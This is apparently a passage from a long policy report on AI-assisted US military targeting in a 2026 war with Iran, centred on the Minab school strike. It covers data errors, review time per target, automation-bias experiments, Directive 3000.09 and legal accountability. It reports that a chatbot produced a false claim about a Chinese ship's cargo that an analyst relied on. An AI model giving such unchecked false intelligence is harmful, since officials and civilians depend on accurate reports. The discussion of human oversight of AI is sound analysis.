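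The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and about equally harmful, but a single mistake at Minab killed more than 150 people. Feldstein warned O'Connor that design flaws can have outsized effects when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. A bad rule in a shared system could affect thousands of files, compared with the few dozen that one analyst's bad habit may spoil, and a small sample of earlier strikes might not reveal the flaw.

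### Errors from people and data

People made targeting errors long before Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. O'Connor adds the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel on the ship. O'Connor writes that there was little or no AI at the time, although the *Vincennes* carried Aegis, an air defence system that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count as an early form of military AI.

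These cases support the Pentagon's case because they show that targeting errors would still happen without AI. The outdated entry behind the Minab strike mostly fits the same pattern. But a chatbot probably produced the false claim about the Chinese ship, so on present evidence, not all the known errors came from people and data.

The claim also holds that the Pentagon can fix what went wrong. Some of the technology exists. Pierson counts the automatic comparison of old and new images as one of two proven uses of computer vision. She compares the ideal arrangement to radiology, where software makes a first pass through the scans and doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. Even many critics of Maven could support investing in an AI program that checked every old target entry this way.

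Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, doubts whether the military will use AI this way. In his experience, civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He told O'Connor that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies what the military does now. For example, Maven's map has outlined schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue since at least 2024, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. If the no-strike list omits a school, an officer could assume the building isn't protected because it has no blue outline.

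Bad data will also take longer to fix than officials imply. Stanley told the House hearing that "it's really a fundamental data problem" underneath the technology questions, and that his office had issued decrees to fix it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that a major Pentagon review found much the same problem twenty years ago. They focus mainly on records about American units and say the sharing of intelligence data has improved more. But Pierson, who wants much wider use of computer vision, warns that identifying targets requires people to constantly update labels as enemies change their equipment and camouflage. Secrecy rules often keep developers from seeing the images they need.

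AI can also fail in ways that better data will not prevent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the military generally lacks tools to warn users when an output is likely to be wrong, and that image classifiers sometimes assign high confidence to wrong answers. They also warn that users may check less because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". Better databases could strengthen that belief, because users would see fewer mistakes.

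### What slowing down would cost

Hegseth's judgement that moving too slowly is the greater risk has the least evidence of any part of the case. The passages of his memo quoted in news reports do not estimate how many lives would be lost either way. At the hearing, Michael spoke of harm to American service members but not to civilians on the other side. Stanley did mention those civilians, but only as people who would benefit from better decisions.

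In some cases, speed has protected people. According to the Washington Institute, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A warning about a missile battery is of little use after half an hour. If an order to slow down had kept this tool from the crews, people could well have died.

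Other examples are more speculative because they rest on guesses about what software would have noticed. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later claimed that they would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. Another told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken a shot he witnessed in 2011, when US forces fired on their own side. A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this is too harsh, because a program can spot civilians whom people miss, but agrees that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think it will largely depend on how well leaders ensure good implementation and human oversight.

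Rushing AI into service can also delay its benefits. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if the Pentagon deploys a model within 30 days without learning how it fails, users will discover the failures themselves and stop trusting it. This happened in Somalia, where special operators disconnected Maven's first algorithms. A few more weeks of testing might have got the software into use sooner.

The Pentagon's way of measuring progress makes this harder to notice. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the January strategy for counting adoption as success and ignoring reliability. That is slightly unfair, because the Department of War (2026) tells Stanley's office in its memo to rank AI projects "by speed and impact", and a tool that doesn't work should have little impact. But a project could score well on both measures if it helped forces strike many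 more targets and nobody counted how many were the wrong targets.

The Pentagon could slow some tasks without slowing others, though officials tend to defend speed as a whole. It could keep sending warnings to pilots in seconds while requiring a recent image before anyone approves a strike on an old, fixed target. It could let Maven track missile launchers at full speed and still test each new language model before analysts use it for intelligence reports. Conley's example is a strong argument against delaying the warnings, but it isn't relevant to how long an officer should spend checking a building that has been on a target list for ten years.

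## Whether human approval amounts to human control

The Pentagon's main reassurance about AI targeting is that people make the final decision. Cooper said so in March, and in May Vice President JD Vance told the Air Force Academy that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, quoted Vance in a letter asking Congress to write the principle into law. The reassurance is probably accurate about procedure, since nothing published about the Iran campaign suggests that software launched a strike on its own. But an officer can approve every strike and still have very little say in what the missiles hit.

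### What "the final decision" could mean

The promise that a person decides could mean any of these:

- A person formally approves each strike. A signature or a click would be enough.
- The person approving has the time and information to disagree, such as a recent image of the building and long enough to look at it.
- People do sometimes disagree with the software or the file, and someone acts on their objections.

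Defenders of the current system mostly describe formal approval. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. It cites the Army's targeting manual, which gives commanders final authority over targets and how much risk to accept. Deptula, the retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the most important question is whether humans will continue to make the decision to strike. The evidence on that question favours the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude, or any other leading AI model, inside an autonomous weapon.

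The Minab strike also had formal approval, but the commanders who gave it apparently never received the analyst's note about the building, which was the most useful information about the target and the only known objection to the strike.

In the case of the Chinese ship, by contrast, someone did check the report, though very late, and officials called off the boarding as a result.

Two cases can't show how often people overrule the software. No public count exists of the Maven suggestions that officers rejected in Iran, and even a count would be hard to interpret. If officers rejected 1 percent, the software might have been right 99 percent of the time, or the officers might have approved nearly everything with little scrutiny. The Pentagon could find out by slipping files with known mistakes into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security agencies test their screeners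 similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published in November, sets out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Lawmakers would learn more from the results of such a test than from another assurance that a human decides.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

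The Pentagon's standard for human involvement is in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

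This is mainly a rule about design. A weapon can satisfy it by giving the operator an opportunity to judge, even if the operator is later too rushed to use it. The directive also doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government defended the word as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. This makes some sense, since a ship's crew under attack can't study each incoming missile, while planners may have months to study a building. But such a flexible standard is very hard to violate. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in its letter that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

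Allied governments are not much more precise. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American wording with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". British doctrine also uses the stronger phrase "meaningful human control", but says this comes about through "context-appropriate human involvement".

The directive almost certainly doesn't cover Maven, because it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon comes close to describing Maven, because such a weapon may use autonomy to identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention and prioritise the ones selected. But the directive covers those functions only when they belong to a weapon, while Maven sends its suggestions to people, who then give orders to separate ships and aircraft. CSIS's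 *Defining Autonomy* proposes changing this by treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

The exclusion matters because the directive contains some useful requirements. Controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the relevant staff must be able to examine and audit the data sources. Applied to Maven, such a rule could mean a screen that shows how old each target entry is. Developers must also test weapons under realistic conditions. Most new types of autonomous weapon need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces can use them, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this in an emergency.

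Extending the directive, as written, to Maven might not have saved the school. Its safety rules are meant to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". At Minab, planners apparently intended to hit the building but were wrong about what it was. The definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, but that doesn't fit well either, because the school itself was on the target list. To cover errors like the one at Minab, the directive would also have to address false beliefs about what a target is.

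The White House has ordered an update to the directive, though not for that reason. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it. According to CSIS, the Pentagon must then review the directive every year. The pressure was mostly for faster adoption. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an earlier Pentagon order requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that officials would reassess existing restraints.

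A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to question whether anyone had properly analysed the risks of such a quick revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by the recommendations of decision-support systems, and what civilian harm staff the Pentagon had assigned to both. He wanted answers by 26 June.

The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from early September, noted that the deadline fell that week and argued that building human control into the systems would achieve more than a better definition. No new text had been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to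 use. The Senate's draft defence bill would apply the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to planning attacks with AI, but NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't explain what such judgement would look like.

### The hearing on 16 September

Critics took their case to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that holds hearings but cannot pass laws. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses:

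- Amanda Klasing, national director of government relations at Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn, co-founder and director of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown, deputy director for technology and human rights at Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston

According to Oliverio, the central warning was that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The five may not all share that view in the same form.

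Critics accept that commanders approve each target, as the manual requires, but doubt that this gives them much control. They argue that an officer at the end of an automated process sees only the targets the software has selected, in the order it has ranked them. The officer can agree with a click, but disagreeing means finding new evidence while other files wait. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that short decision times and a tendency to trust machines can turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Whether the critics are right depends on how long reviewers have, what evidence they see and how readily they defer to the software.

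The evidence the commission put into the hearing record includes Yuval Abraham's 2024 article for +972 Magazine about Lavender, the system Israel used to find suspected militants in Gaza. One Israeli intelligence officer told Abraham that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and others said the main check was whether the target was a man. According to the article, the military knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts examined targets independently. If the officers were right, Lavender is a clear case of formal approval without a real chance to disagree, though it is not evidence of what American officers did in Iran.

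In August, the New York Times reported that a drone guided entirely by AI had killed three Ukrainians. A rule requiring human approval could prevent an attack like that, but it would not have changed how Lavender was used, because a person already approved each target.

In response to these dangers, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which the commission also entered in the record, calls on companies and governments to stop providing AI for the military kill chain. In its June briefing for UN talks, Human Rights Watch describes more than a decade of work on what happens when militaries remove "meaningful human control" from decisions to use force. Meaningful control requires more than a signature, but groups and governments disagree about how much more.

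Chapa, who has flown drones for the US Air Force, argued in his book *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* (2022) that crews thousands of miles from the battlefield still make real moral judgements about killing. This view leaves more room for military AI than the joint statement does, because it implies that technology doesn't by itself remove human judgement from a decision. But a drone crew may watch a single house for hours before firing, while an officer with a long queue of targets may see the house only as an entry in a file.

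A total ban would remove uses of AI that could help reviewers question a proposed target, such as a program that flags a building whose appearance has changed. The critics' stronger argument is that officials should have to show that reviewers can catch mistakes at the pace the software makes possible.

### How long each target gets

US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. A single team reviewing every target in that time without a break would have had about 86 seconds per target. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes per target.

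Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'* cites a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Army said it had identified 55 targets a day with AI on a recent deployment and could reach 5,000 a day with more advanced tools.

| Targets a day | Where the number comes from | One team | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
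| 55 | Army deployment with AI | 26 minutes | over 4 hours |
| 340 | Average over the first 38 days in Iran | about 4 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 | First day in Iran | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 | The Army's hope for future tools | 17 seconds | about 3 minutes |

These times are probably misleading for the first day in Iran, because the United States had been drawing up target lists for decades and staff could review many of the files before the war. Ten teams working ten hours a day for four weeks could have spent nearly three hours on each of 1,000 targets. If ten teams had also worked around the clock on the usual final review in the 48 hours before the war, they could have spent almost half an hour per target on that review.

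The Pentagon has not said how many reviewers it had or how they divided the work, so the actual review time could be well above or below these figures. Some targets also need much less attention than others. Confirming a transmitting radar may take a minute, which leaves more time for an old building in a town. Several targets may also share one location, as they apparently did at Minab, so one good image could be enough to check several of them.

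Preparing a target in advance helps only if the information is still correct at the time of the strike. People had reportedly reviewed the Minab site several times over the years without correcting the information about it. A reviewer may learn more from two minutes with a new satellite image than from three hours with an old file. Time spent on each target is therefore a poor measure of control unless it is clear what the reviewer looked at.

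The calculation is more worrying for later in the war. Once US forces had struck most of the targets on the old lists, staff had to find new ones, and they no longer had months to prepare each file. The average of 340 targets a day was lower than the first day's total, but staff probably had to do a larger share of the work on the day of the strike. Commanders also can't split their own review among ten teams. A general who examined all 340 himself would have about four minutes for each, even if he never slept or did any other work, so he would have to approve many of them based on his staff's work.

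### How many mistakes reviewers would miss

The number of mistakes that get past human reviewers depends on how many wrong files reach them and what share they catch. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets where 2 percent of the files are wrong, reviewers have 20 mistakes to find. Two get through if they catch 90 percent, and ten if they catch 50 percent.

| Wrong files per 1,000 before review | Left if reviewers catch 90% | Left if reviewers catch 50% |
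|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | fewer than 1 | 2 |

If human reviewers catch 50 percent of wrong targets instead of 90 percent, five times as many get through. The first 38 days of the war involved roughly 13,000 targets. If 2 percent of those were wrong before review, 26 would remain at the 90 percent catch rate and 130 at the 50 percent rate.

Better software may not make targeting safer if people trust it more and catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose 2 percent of files are wrong and reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors, so two wrong targets per 1,000 files get through. If a new system cuts the error rate to 1 percent but reviewers catch only half of the errors, five get through. The error rate would have to fall to 0.4 percent to bring that number back down to two.

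Adding reviewers helps less when they all rely on the same information. Three people who each catch half of the mistakes would together miss only one in eight if their errors were independent. But if they all read the same outdated file, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and the third reviewer will add almost nothing. The analysts, lawyers and commanders in the Pentagon's process may each work carefully and still depend on one label in one database. Checking an independent source, such as a recent image or the school's website, would probably catch more mistakes than adding another officer.

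### Experiments on automation bias

The 90 and 50 percent figures are illustrations, because the Pentagon has not published real ones. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, give some idea of how easily people can miss a machine's mistakes.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), reports the largest experiment on how people respond to AI advice in a military task. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Participants answered, saw advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how well tested the adviser seemed to be.

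People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate their own competence. Task difficulty and participants' confidence in their own ability also affected how much they relied on AI.

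That result may fit the Pentagon's chatbot users better than its targeting specialists. Most GenAI.mil users had not used AI at the Pentagon before the platform launched, and many of them presumably now know a little about it. The analyst who relied on a chatbot for the Chinese ship's cargo may have been one of them, but nothing is publicly known about that person's experience.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a task closer to a strike decision. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of the images from memory and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them. Its advice was random, but participants changed their minds in most cases when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell well below its initial level. It was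 reasonable for them to doubt themselves after such a brief look at each image, but much less reasonable to trust random advice.

These participants were ordinary adults, not intelligence officers, and medicine offers better evidence about professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with help from what they believed was an AI system. The suggested rating was wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main test. When the suggestion was correct, the least and most experienced groups both rated about 80 percent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group rated about 20 percent correctly and the most experienced about 46 percent. Even the most experienced radiologists went along with many wrong suggestions, although they could see the images themselves.

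Training people to use AI may not solve this either. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from a language model. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those who received correct advice. The trial was small, and its doctors faced a much higher share of wrong advice than a working system should give, but they did not have to use the advice and could check it against other sources.

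None of these percentages is a reliable estimate for Central Command. Targeting staff usually work in groups, lawyers examine their work, and they know that an error may kill people, all of which could make them more careful than someone answering questions on a screen. The Royal Australian Air Force has described a US Air Force exercise in which AI recommended targets and human judgement complemented its recommendations. That is encouraging, but the account gives no figures for how often people caught a wrong recommendation.

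Other differences make real targeting harder than the experiments. Radiologists had the whole scan in front of them, while an officer may see a label that someone else wrote years ago. Mistakes in a good targeting system are also rare, so a reviewer might approve hundreds of correct files before seeing a bad one, and staying alert for that long is difficult. Officers may also never find out that they approved a mistake, whereas a radiologist may later learn from a biopsy that a rating was wrong.

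## Who is accountable for an error made with AI

A person or body is accountable for a decision if others can demand an explanation, judge it and impose consequences. By early December 2026 the US government had not published an explanation of the Minab strike. As far as is publicly known, it had punished nobody and paid nothing to the victims' families. Secrecy and weak enforcement explain more of this delay than software does, although some critics of military AI would expect such an outcome because they think nobody can answer for a decision that analysts, software and commanders share.

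Each kind of accountability has its own test, so a government may owe compensation for a strike even if nobody who took part in it committed a crime.

| Kind of accountability | Test | Who could apply it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state, under international law | Did US forces attack a civilian building or fail to take feasible precautions? | An international court, if it has jurisdiction; UN bodies can only report | A UN mission found grounds to believe it was a war crime; the United States rejected the report |
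| Commanders and others, under criminal law | Did someone break the laws of war on purpose or, on a wider view, recklessly? | US courts, foreign courts and, in rare cases, the International Criminal Court | No known charges |
| Service members, under military discipline | Did someone neglect a duty they knew about or should have known about? | Their commanders or a court-martial | No known punishment |
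| Software suppliers | Did a defect, or a failure to warn about one, cause the harm? | US courts, or the Pentagon through its contracts | No known lawsuit or penalty |
| Political leaders | Can they explain and justify what happened? | Congress and voters | Inquiry unpublished, no public answers to lawmakers' main letters |

### The duty to check a target

The main rules on choosing targets come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Kumar (2026) writes that the United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the duty to take precautions as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. Kumar teaches law at Columbia and works for Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned for an investigation.

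Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. What is feasible depends on the time, information and resources available. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile can check very little. The planners of the Iran campaign had years to examine a fixed building, and the sports field was visible in satellite images. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike published by Just Security, finds the use of such an old file difficult to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible.

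The same analysis raises a second possible breach, because the duty of care continues after the first missile lands. This argument relies on early reports of three missiles with pauses between them, which later reconstructions contradict. The concern applies much better to the renewed attack on the base hours later.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual sets a more lenient standard than the treaty. Since 2023 it has told forces to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. But it also says forces must judge in good faith on the information available at the time, and that poor military judgement doesn't by itself breach the duty to take precautions. Kumar contrasts this with Australia, France and several other countries, which interpret the duty as requiring accurate intelligence about protected places before an attack.

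Accountability depends heavily on which information counts as "available." The label on the officers' screens described a military building, while an analyst's doubts about it were in a separate tool and the school's own website was on the open internet. If only the information on the screen counts, a military could reduce its legal duties by giving its officers worse software. The standard in Just Security avoids this result because it requires the officers' belief to be reasonable as well as sincere. It is hard to call a belief about a fixed building reasonable if nobody had looked at a recent picture.

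### Why a mistake is not automatically a war crime

A state breaks the law of war if its forces fail to take feasible precautions. For a war crime, a court must also find that a particular person had a guilty state of mind. Suppose an officer approved the strike on the school. The legal result would depend on what the officer knew:

- The officer checked a recent image, but it was misleading. Under the Pentagon's good-faith rule, this would probably not be a violation at all.
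- The officer should have looked for a recent image but never thought of it. This is negligence. It breaches the duty to verify the target, but it would not normally be a war crime.
- The officer knew the file could well be wrong and approved the strike anyway. This is recklessness, and lawyers disagree about whether it is enough.
- The officer knew the building was a working school. Attacking it would be a war crime under every standard.

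The disagreement over recklessness is mostly about which law applies. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully", and Kumar cites several other authorities for the same view. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge, as US military law generally does. A prosecution under the Rome Statute is therefore unlikely to succeed if the strike was a targeting mistake, according to Just Security. In a joint statement on 2 April, more than 100 international law experts in the United States said the strike probably violated the law of war and could also be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless.

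Amnesty International (2026) made a similar distinction in March. If the attackers failed to recognise the school, Amnesty would call this gross negligence and a serious violation. If they knew that a school stood beside the base but took no precautions, such as attacking at night, it would want a war crimes investigation.

Marta Bo, a researcher in The Hague, goes further in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She argues that the failure to take precautions was so apparent that it would be difficult to say the targeting staff had not at least accepted the risk. This is probably too strong, because the painted walls and sports field prove that someone should have noticed the school, but not that anyone did. An officer who had noticed it would also have had little reason to fire a cruise missile at it.

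All of these legal opinions date from March and April, when the published evidence pointed to an old label that everyone had overlooked. Just Security said commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them about the building. In July, CNN's sources said commanders had bypassed warnings about old data to save time. If that is true, the commanders knew they were taking a risk, which moves the case from negligence towards recklessness.

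The size of that risk still matters. If one in ten of the old entries was wrong, a commander who approved 50 of them unchecked could expect to hit about five wrong targets, and most people would call that reckless. If only one in a thousand was wrong, the same decision would look more like ordinary carelessness. The Pentagon hasn't published an error rate for the entries and may never have worked one out.

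### The UN mission's finding

The UN Human Rights Council created its fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022, after the Iranian government responded violently to mass protests. The mission has three independent experts, led by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain. Their report, published on 17 September 2026, also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people, so it is hard to dismiss the experts as biased toward that government.

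On Minab, the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission found that the school was clearly identifiable and that the building was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. It concluded that the United States had aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian.

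Under the law of war, any attack that is not directed at a specific military objective is indiscriminate, however accurate the weapon. The mission could therefore call the school strike indiscriminate even though the missile was precise and hit the building it was aimed at. It could also accuse the United States of a war crime without claiming that anyone wanted to hit a school. The mission reached the same overall finding about a strike that hit a sports hall and homes in Lamerd and killed 22 people. Central Command denies responsibility for that strike.

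The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal court's. It is met when the information would lead a careful, objective person to conclude that the events happened as described. This is enough to justify a criminal investigation but not to convict anyone. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran used the same standard in its 2025 report on the Iranian authorities' treatment of protesters. The mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes, but courts could use its evidence later.

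That evidence has important gaps. According to the transcript in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), Hossain told the council on 21 September that the mission had interviewed 73 witnesses and examined satellite images, videos and 75 documents from the Iranian government. But the interviews cover the whole report, including the killing of protesters, so fewer than 73 witnesses must have spoken about Minab. The mission could not enter Iran. Washington did not answer its requests for information and meetings in June, and *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports three unanswered letters.

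Without American records, the mission had much stronger evidence of what the building was than of what the officers knew about it, and recklessness depends on what they knew. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, finds the case against Iran's government convincing but thinks the mission could have said more to make the case against the United States. The finding on recklessness is probably best read as a strong reason to open the American files. The finding that US forces broke the duty to verify the target is much better supported.

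The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. *US withdraws from UN Human Rights Council* (2026), from Iranian state television's PressTV, reported that Washington had formally left the council one day after the report. This claim needs caution because Trump had already ordered an end to US participation in February 2025, and the United States was not an elected member at the time.

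### Enforcement and compensation

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever officer or program made the mistake, so Iran would not have to identify the person who failed to update the file. It would still need a court to hear its claim, and the International Court of Justice can normally do so only if both states have accepted its authority. The UN Security Council could act instead, but the United States can veto its decisions. DAWN, a US advocacy group that works on the Middle East, wants an emergency session of the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly could condemn the strike, but it can't force the United States to pay compensation.

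*UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the mission called for full compensation for the victims and guarantees that such attacks would not happen again. Kumar explains that after mistaken strikes, the Pentagon has usually made voluntary "ex gratia" payments that admit no wrongdoing. These payments are not meant to meet the international standard of full reparation, which also includes measures such as medical care and rehabilitation.

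In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down their airliner in 1988, without admitting liability. Iran had sued at the International Court of Justice, relying partly on a friendship treaty that the United States has since ended, and the settlement still took nearly eight years. No payment or offer is known for Minab, and one seems unlikely while the two countries are at war.

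### Prosecution and discipline

The International Criminal Court would have difficulty taking the case, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. The Security Council could refer the case, but the United States could veto the referral. Iran could accept the court's authority for events on its territory, but this could expose Iranian officials to prosecution for their treatment of protesters. Courts in other countries can sometimes try foreigners for war crimes. They would need the names of suspects, and the Pentagon has not released any.

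American prosecutors have a narrower law. Just Security explains that the federal war crimes statute covers murder and intentional serious injury but excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks. The statute also lets the defence secretary give an opinion on whether to prosecute. Military courts usually charge service members under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which has no specific war crimes offences, so prosecutors would have to use offences such as murder. Even Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer who generally doubts that mistaken strikes are unlawful, thinks these fit targeting decisions very badly.

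Senior officers could also be held accountable through "command responsibility", which makes commanders criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they failed to prevent or punish them. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" about the crimes. Just Security describes the test as actual knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information, but that test applies to civilian superiors. Even then, a prosecutor would first have to prove that a subordinate had committed a war crime, and there would be no such crime if the subordinates were only negligent.

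According to Just Security, dereliction of duty is the most realistic charge. Under Article 92 of the military code, a prosecutor must show that a service member had a duty, knew about it or should have known, and failed to perform it, wilfully or through negligence. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. An officer who had to check the age of the target data and skipped the check would be an obvious candidate, if investigators could identify one.

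According to Just Security, the charge applies only to uniformed service members, so it could not be brought against a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who left the entry unchanged. That analyst could still be fired, but for a different reason. Most military offences must also be charged within five years. It is probably too late to charge anyone who ignored an analyst's warning about Minab in 2019, but an officer who skipped a check in February 2026 could face a court-martial until 2031.

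Less formal discipline is more common, but Kumar writes that the Pentagon has disciplined people in only a few cases of mistaken strikes. He adds that its inquiries have covered its own rules of engagement but not war crimes. After the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the military punished 16 people, mostly with reprimands or removal from their posts, and prosecuted none. It acknowledged that some had broken the law of armed conflict but reserved the term "war crimes" for intentional acts. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

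None of these cases involved a language model, so AI can't explain the lack of punishment. The Belgrade case is the most similar to Minab, and the CIA decided whom to punish for it in less than a year.

### Whether the suppliers could be liable

A company that sells a defective product can normally be sued for the harm it causes, but American courts have made a large exception for military equipment. The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* generally protects a supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

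Relatives of some of those killed on the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 sued both the US government and the companies that had built Aegis, the ship's computerized combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, ruling that the government could not be sued for negligence in combat and that the families could not get around this by suing the manufacturers. Parents from Minab who sued Palantir would face the same argument.

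The facts might not help a case against the companies either. Bo writes that platforms like Maven let planners choose which datasets to use, and include functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks. If Central Command had such functions and switched them off or ignored them, it was responsible for the failure. If the Pentagon never asked for them, Palantir could reply that it had delivered what the customer ordered. The companies would be in most trouble if they had known that Maven displayed old entries as current and had not told the Pentagon. Nothing published so far suggests this, although nobody outside the government and the companies could easily know.

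Anthropic is further removed from the error, since even its chief executive did not know how the military had used its software in Iran. A supplier with so little information can't be expected to correct a particular target file. But if suppliers can't see how their products fail, they also can't warn anyone, so the protection for military contractors depends on warnings they may never be able to give.

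The Pentagon can hold suppliers to account more simply by reducing or cancelling their contracts. It did cancel one with Anthropic, but the reason was the company's limits on military use. Palantir's Maven got permanent status nine days after the strike. This was reasonable if Maven worked as intended and the fault was in the data, but the Pentagon has not said that it checked.

### Congress and the voters

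Congress can demand an explanation without proof of a crime. Members can question officials in public, and committees can order them to hand over documents. So far, most of the pressure has come in letters. The House Democrats who asked in March about AI's role also asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a possible war crime. Forty-six Democratic senators wrote separately to Hegseth to ask whether the military was following its rules for preventing war crimes, and Senator Kaine sent his own letter in July.

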